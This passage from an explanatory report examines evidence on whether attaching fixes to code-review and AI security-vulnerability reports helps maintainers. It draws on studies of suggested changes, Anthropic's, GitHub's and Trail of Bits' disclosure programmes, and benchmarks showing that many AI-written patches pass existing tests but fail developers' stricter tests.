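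Cursor reports that over 70% of the bugs Bugbot reports are resolved, which is much higher than 31%. One likely reason is that Zhong and colleagues counted every conversation in an unmerged pull request as leading to no change, whereas Cursor measures what authors have resolved by the time the code is merged.

### One-click suggestions from people

GitHub introduced one-click suggestions in 2018. Reviewers could already paste replacement code into an ordinary comment, but the code's author had to copy it by hand. *Understanding the Impact of GitHub Suggested Changes on Recommendations between Developers* (Brown and Parnin, 2020) compared the two methods in 22 projects, using 17,712 one-click suggestions and 6,937 ordinary comments that contained code. Both kinds of comment include code, so the comparison tests the effect of making a fix easier to apply, not the effect of including one.

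Brown and Parnin conclude that the one-click format helped developers make suggestions and decide what to do with them more quickly. This supports the idea that attaching a fix makes it easier to agree, but it doesn't show whether the quicker decisions were better or worse. Nearly half of the one-click suggestions came from a single project, QMK Firmware, so its developers' habits may have strongly influenced the results.

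Faster decisions about individual suggestions do not necessarily make the whole review faster. *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?* (2025) covers 46 GitHub projects. Pull requests with suggestions had a higher merge rate but took significantly longer to resolve, and the suggestions did not make the code less complex. Reviewers may write more suggestions for pull requests that need more work, which would explain at least some of the extra time. They may also suggest code mainly when they already want to merge the change, which would help explain the higher merge rate.

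### What a fix rate leaves out

A fix rate, the share of flags that lead to a repair, can understate a tool's accuracy. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, another analyser for Java, during a company-wide week devoted to the task. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of the warnings (44%) but fixed only 640 (16%). Sadowski and colleagues explain that many of the warnings were about actual bugs, but that a significant fraction of these were not important enough to fix.

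A programmer with limited time can reasonably leave a rare bug unfixed, but a rater should still confirm that the bug exists. A tool tuned only for a high fix rate would stop reporting such bugs.

Difficult repairs also lower the acceptance rate. When Tricorder began to show certain checks for C++ code, violations in Google's code fell for some checks but only stopped growing for others, which typically needed more complicated repairs that went beyond the flagged lines. Google requires a new Tricorder check to report a problem that is easy to understand and has a clear fix, so the company's high acceptance rates partly reflect which problems it allows the tools to report.

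A fix rate can also make a tool look better than it is, because it counts needless and wrong edits. Changing `!=` to `equals`, for example, would have been wrong. Tool makers could avoid much of this uncertainty by hiding the fix for a random half of the flags and asking experts to check a sample from each half. They would then know how often people accepted real and spurious flags, with and without a fix.

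### What developers say about fixes

Developers generally like to receive fixes. The programmers Johnson and colleagues interviewed in 2013 wanted to preview them, and most of the maintainers who heard from the SpongeBugs researchers welcomed the offer. Google has also sent developers patches for problems in code already in use. In a survey of the recipients, 57% were happy to receive the patch, 41% were neutral, and 2% responded negatively, complaining that it had created busywork.

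Google also asked developers how serious such problems were. Some had received a patch for a problem in existing code, while others had encountered the same kind of problem as a compiler error, which stops a program from building until someone fixes it. Developers considered 74% of the compiler errors to be "real problems", compared with 21% of the problems in existing code. They rated 6% of the compiler errors as critical and none of the problems in existing code.

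These answers suggest that people can welcome a fix without believing that it repairs a real flaw, an attitude that is reasonable for the code's owner but not for a rater. If the same people rated the patches and the problems, and each was thinking of one patch, more than a third of them were happy to receive a fix for something they didn't consider a real problem.

The survey can't show that the patches made the problems seem less serious. Sadowski and colleagues think the difference arises because testing and review have usually caught the worst errors by the time code is in use. Google's compiler errors also come with a suggested fix whenever possible, so both groups may have seen suggested fixes.

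A suggestion can also be useful after the immediate repair. In the survey for *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, developers reported that they mostly searched for old suggestions to find the reason for a change or an example of code. A suggested fix that explains a project's conventions may therefore help people with later work, which an acceptance rate would not measure.

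Surveys of people who use AI reviewers are also favourable. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Qodo, which sells such a tool, based on a survey of 609 developers. Among those who used AI review, 81% reported better quality and 69% reported improved speed. The respondents gave their impressions of the whole tool, and nobody checked whether they had confirmed the right flags. The grading experiment at Kanpur also suggested that people may be poor judges of how much a fix has helped them.

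## Security reports from AI that arrive with patches

In 2026, AI models began to find security flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers could confirm and repair them. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes go into a project. Some of them asked people who reported flaws to send patches too, and several companies started sending them. These cases resemble AI-assisted review more closely than most of the experiments do, because an AI system reports a flaw and a person decides whether it is right, but nobody set them up to measure what the patch adds.

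### From false reports to too many real ones

The first complaints were about reports of flaws that did not exist. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, said "AI slop" in vulnerability reports was overwhelming his project. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes how cURL stopped paying for reports, which Stenberg hoped would discourage people from sending slop. By April 2026, he no longer considered slop a problem. The project was receiving more reports, and the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities was higher than in 2024. The end of the payments and better AI models may both have contributed.

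Good reports also add work, because most real flaws need a repair. Stenberg expected good reports to worsen the overload for projects that couldn't add maintainers.

Elsewhere, poor submissions are still common. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the code changes their projects receive are low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. That category can include good code written with AI, so the survey doesn't show how many changes were wrong. But these submissions are code changes that someone has to read, so asking for more patches could add to the reviewing work.

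### What happened to Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has published figures for each stage between an AI model's first output and a repaired program. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms check some of the candidate flaws by reproducing the problem and judging its severity, then write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to the maintainers directly, sometimes because they ask for them unchecked.

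The table compares the May figures, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* and Anthropic's post, with the November figures on Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The November figures include findings from other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
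| Confirmed by outside firms | 1,726 (90.8% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of those reported) | 629 (12.4%) |

Most of the reports went out without an outside check, which some press accounts missed. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, for example, describes all 1,596 vulnerabilities in the May figures as verified.

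The high confirmation rates measure only whether the flaws exist. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rates include duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. A maintainer might leave a flaw alone because the affected code isn't normally reachable, just as the shop's rating function might never receive an empty list. The model was less reliable about severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

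An acknowledgement only means that a maintainer replied. By November, the share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, but the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of the flaws without a patch may not need one, because the unchecked reports can include false positives. The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic removed many of its own duplicate reports from the November totals.

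In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for patching a flaw before its details become public. Some had probably released patches without announcing them. Others had too much work, and a few had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

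Some of Anthropic's reports probably included patches, so these figures don't show what happens when reports arrive without them. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), Anthropic includes a candidate patch whenever its tools produce one, labels where the patch came from, and offers to help the maintainer turn it into a finished repair. The dashboard doesn't separate reports with patches from those without.

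Organisations that repaired their own code fixed flaws faster. Anthropic reports that customers of Claude Security, which finds flaws and can propose fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. It also reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, though that total doesn't show how many of the fixes began as AI-written patches. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies being able to assign staff to their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

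### The demand for patches

In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Many were duplicates, because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He said bug reporters who wanted to add value should read the documentation and "create a patch too", instead of sending reports they didn't understand.

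A patch can save a maintainer work, and it used to be a sign that the reporter had studied the problem. That sign is weaker now because language models can also write plausible patches for bugs that don't exist. Patches don't prevent duplicate reports, and if ten people report the same bug with ten different patches, the maintainers have more to compare than if the reports had come without patches.

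GitHub began to require a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw and do concrete harm, because its security team was receiving AI-assisted reports of attacks that worked only in theory. When a reported flaw isn't real, a working demonstration is much harder to produce than a plausible patch. GitHub and Linux may have asked for different things partly because GitHub needed to know which reports to take seriously, while the kernel's maintainers also had to repair the bugs.

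Even good patches can pile up awaiting review. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, advises companies not to turn a backlog of alerts into a backlog of pull requests. He wants every proposed fix to come with evidence that it removes the weakness without breaking anything else. He also says GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests. But he leaves customers to decide which ones to merge, so whoever approves a patch still has to judge it.

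### Programmes that check reports before sending them

In November 2026, GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot in which people checked the AI's findings and worked out fixes before contacting maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how the companies reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. The pilot has the same name, Codename MDASH, as a security scanner that Microsoft introduced in May in *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

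A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps in Microsoft and GitHub's trial. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each flaw was real and worked out a specific fix. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases.

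A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour before starting a repair, and that reports with checked suggestions made the work much more efficient. The suggestions may have helped by explaining the flaws, but checking the findings first probably saved far more time. At half an hour each, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours to read, compared with about 50 hours for the 99 reports.

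Trail of Bits, a security company, runs a larger programme with OpenAI called Patch the Planet. Its engineers use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, check the results and work with maintainers on repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports on the first week, which covered 19 projects. The engineers opened 64 pull requests, and maintainers merged 37 (58%). They also filed 51 public issues (written problem reports), and 19 (37%) soon closed with a fix.

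That isn't a fair comparison of flags with and without patches. Many of the pull requests added tests, security scanning or features that maintainers already wanted, so not all of them corresponded to a flaw. An issue also stays open until someone writes the repair, which a pull request already includes.

Maintainers can also fix flaws quickly without using someone else's patch. Trail of Bits privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication. In one, after a program saved and reloaded a cookie, the cookie could become available to more websites than intended. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. They knew the code well, so they may have found it easier to write their own fixes than to check a stranger's.

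A later tally on the Trail of Bits website lists 2,036 reports across 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of these (23%), and fixes for another 213 (10%) were awaiting a decision. The website labels the other 1,357 "reported + confirmed". Maintainers may not have confirmed all of them, because the total of 2,036 includes reports closed during triage, the first check of whether a report deserves attention.

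Trail of Bits found that written guidance about a project was especially useful for filtering out false positives. The security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, greatly reduced their number among the AI's candidate flaws. Such documents describe which attacks the software should resist and which it leaves its users to handle, information that a patch rarely contains.

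The Apache Software Foundation, which supports several hundred open-source projects, also attached a separately reviewed draft patch to each finding from its AI scans, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. The project's own committee then assessed the finding and decided whether and when to act on it.

| Programme | What came with the report | Who checked it first | What maintainers did |
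|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosures | A candidate patch if the tools produced one | Outside firms for 1,862 reports, with no independent check of the other 3,225 | Patched 629 of 5,087 flaws |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | A specific proposed solution | GitHub's and Microsoft's researchers | Repaired 55 of 99 flaws |
| Patch the Planet | Often a pull request, sometimes with new tests | Trail of Bits engineers | Merged fixes for 466 of 2,036 reports |
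| Apache scans | A draft patch | A separate reviewer of the patch | Each project decided for itself |

The pilot's repair rate of 56% is more than four times Anthropic's 12%, but this doesn't show that patches caused the difference. The pilot covered only six projects, all of which had received support from a GitHub fund for open-source security, and people had checked every report. The programmes also ran for different lengths of time and reported different mixes of serious and minor flaws. None of them had a control group of comparable maintainers who received equally well-checked reports without a suggested fix.

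Oliveira says that customers who received suggestions from an earlier version of GitHub's automatic fixing tool repaired their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of "human-only baselines". This is some evidence that suggested fixes help people act on flags. But Oliveira doesn't explain in the interview how GitHub chose the baselines, and customers who adopted the tool may already have been more determined to clear their backlog. Like other fix rates, this one may include unnecessary or wrong repairs.

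### How often AI patches are wrong

Researchers have measured the quality of AI patches more carefully than maintainers' reactions to them. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI models on 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. Each patch had to build, stop the failure that revealed the bug, and pass the project's existing tests. They then ran it against the tests that the project's developers had added when they fixed the bug, which the AI models had not seen.

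| Model | Stopped the original failure | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the original failure in 101 of the 112 cases but passed the developers' new tests in only 68. About a third of the patches that appeared to work therefore failed these stricter tests. The existing tests did little to identify the faulty patches, since nearly all patches passed them.

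One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which makes a list of values between two limits. The call `range(9.9, [])`, whose second limit is an empty list, crashed the program. PHP gives each type of value an internal number, and the function added the numbers for the two limits' types to decide whether to treat both limits as text. For some pairs of different types, the total was high enough that the function tried to read a number as text.

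PHP's developers replaced the faulty sum with a direct check of the two types. Le and colleagues compare this repair with a more defensive patch, which amounts to the following:

```
+ if either limit is not text:
+     stop with an error message
  read both limits as text
```

This patch also prevents the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a mixture of numbers and text, so `range(9.9, '0')` should return a list of numbers counting down from 9.9. With the defensive patch, it produces an error instead. The faulty sum that caused the crash still sends mixed values to the wrong part of the code. The developers' new test checks for the exact list that this call should return, so the defensive patch fails it.

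Until the developers wrote that test, the defensive patch would have been a deceptive fix, like those in the 2024 repair experiment. The extra check also looks sensible, so a maintainer who had just seen the crash might approve it without thinking about calls that mix numbers and text.

Some of the developers' tests are incomplete, and others may reject a reasonable patch that behaves slightly differently from the developers' own. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. The bugs they studied came from projects with working tests and clear records, and such projects may not be typical. The pass rate rose with each successive model, so newer models may do better still.

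A demonstration of the bug can make an AI patch look better without making it much more likely to be correct. In another test, Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 a short, readable program to trigger each of 62 bugs in projects written in Go. The share of patches that stopped the failure rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. If a report includes both a demonstration and a patch that defeats it, the patch may stop that particular failure without fully fixing the bug.

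Less demanding checks produce much higher scores. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 security repair tasks in SEC-bench. But SEC-bench tested each patch against only one demonstration of the flaw, and the model may have memorized some of the published repairs during training.

1Password, best known for its password manager, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in its own research. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities in programs such as Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They varied the instructions, the accuracy of the information in them, and whether the model could test its work. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and made no mistaken changes to the program's behaviour.

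Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the attack routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. Sometimes they subtly changed what the program did. The paper illustrates these limits with a case study of two patches from Patch the Planet, so expert review before submission may not catch every problem.

The company chose vulnerabilities with complicated official fixes that spanned several parts of the program, so the result probably doesn't apply to routine flaws. The two AI models also did much of the grading, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, or to add or hide vulnerabilities, than to fix known ones. Six difficult cases are too few to support such a general claim, but the types of failure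 match those in the larger study.

### Evidence for the flaw and evidence for the patch

A security report can contain a demonstration of the flaw, a patch and test results. Each supports different conclusions, and a maintainer who judges them together may trust the patch because the demonstration is convincing.

| Evidence | Does it show that the flaw exists? | Does it show that the patch is right? |
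|---|---|---|
| The demonstration causes a failure in the original program | Yes, although the flaw may not matter in practice | No |
| The demonstration no longer causes a failure after the patch | It adds little | Only for that input |
| The patched program passes the existing tests | No | Only for behaviour that the tests cover |
| The patched program passes tests of what the maintainers intended | No, unless the original program fails them | This is the best evidence of the four, but the tests may be incomplete |

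Maintainers can run the demonstration without looking at the patch. If the program fails in the way the report describes, the flag is probably right even if the patch is bad. They still have to decide whether an attacker could cause the same failure in normal use.

The available figures suggest that AI flags are now more reliable than AI patches, at least for security flaws in code. Imagine 100 unchecked reports, each with a patch. If 94% of the flags are real, as in Anthropic's checked sample, and 61% of the patches for real flaws pass the maintainers' tests, as with Opus 4.7, the reports divide as follows:

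```
Real flaw, patch passes:  94 × 0.61 = about 57
Real flaw, patch fails:   94 − 57   = about 37
Spurious flag:            100 − 94  = 6
```

The two rates come from different bugs and mostly different models, so the result is only illustrative. But a maintainer who rejected every report with a bad patch would dismiss about 37 real flaws, and one who applied the patch whenever the flaw was real would apply about 37 bad patches. In these conditions, the more tempting mistake is the second, which is to trust a patch because the reported flaw is real, rather than to believe a false report because its patch looks good.

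When a report arrives, the tests that would best separate good patches from bad ones usually don't exist yet. In Le and colleagues' data, the developers wrote those tests as part of their own repairs. So someone has to work out what the program should do with similar inputs, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, before judging the patch. A maintainer who has done that work may be able to write the repair without the suggested fix, as aiohttp's maintainers did.
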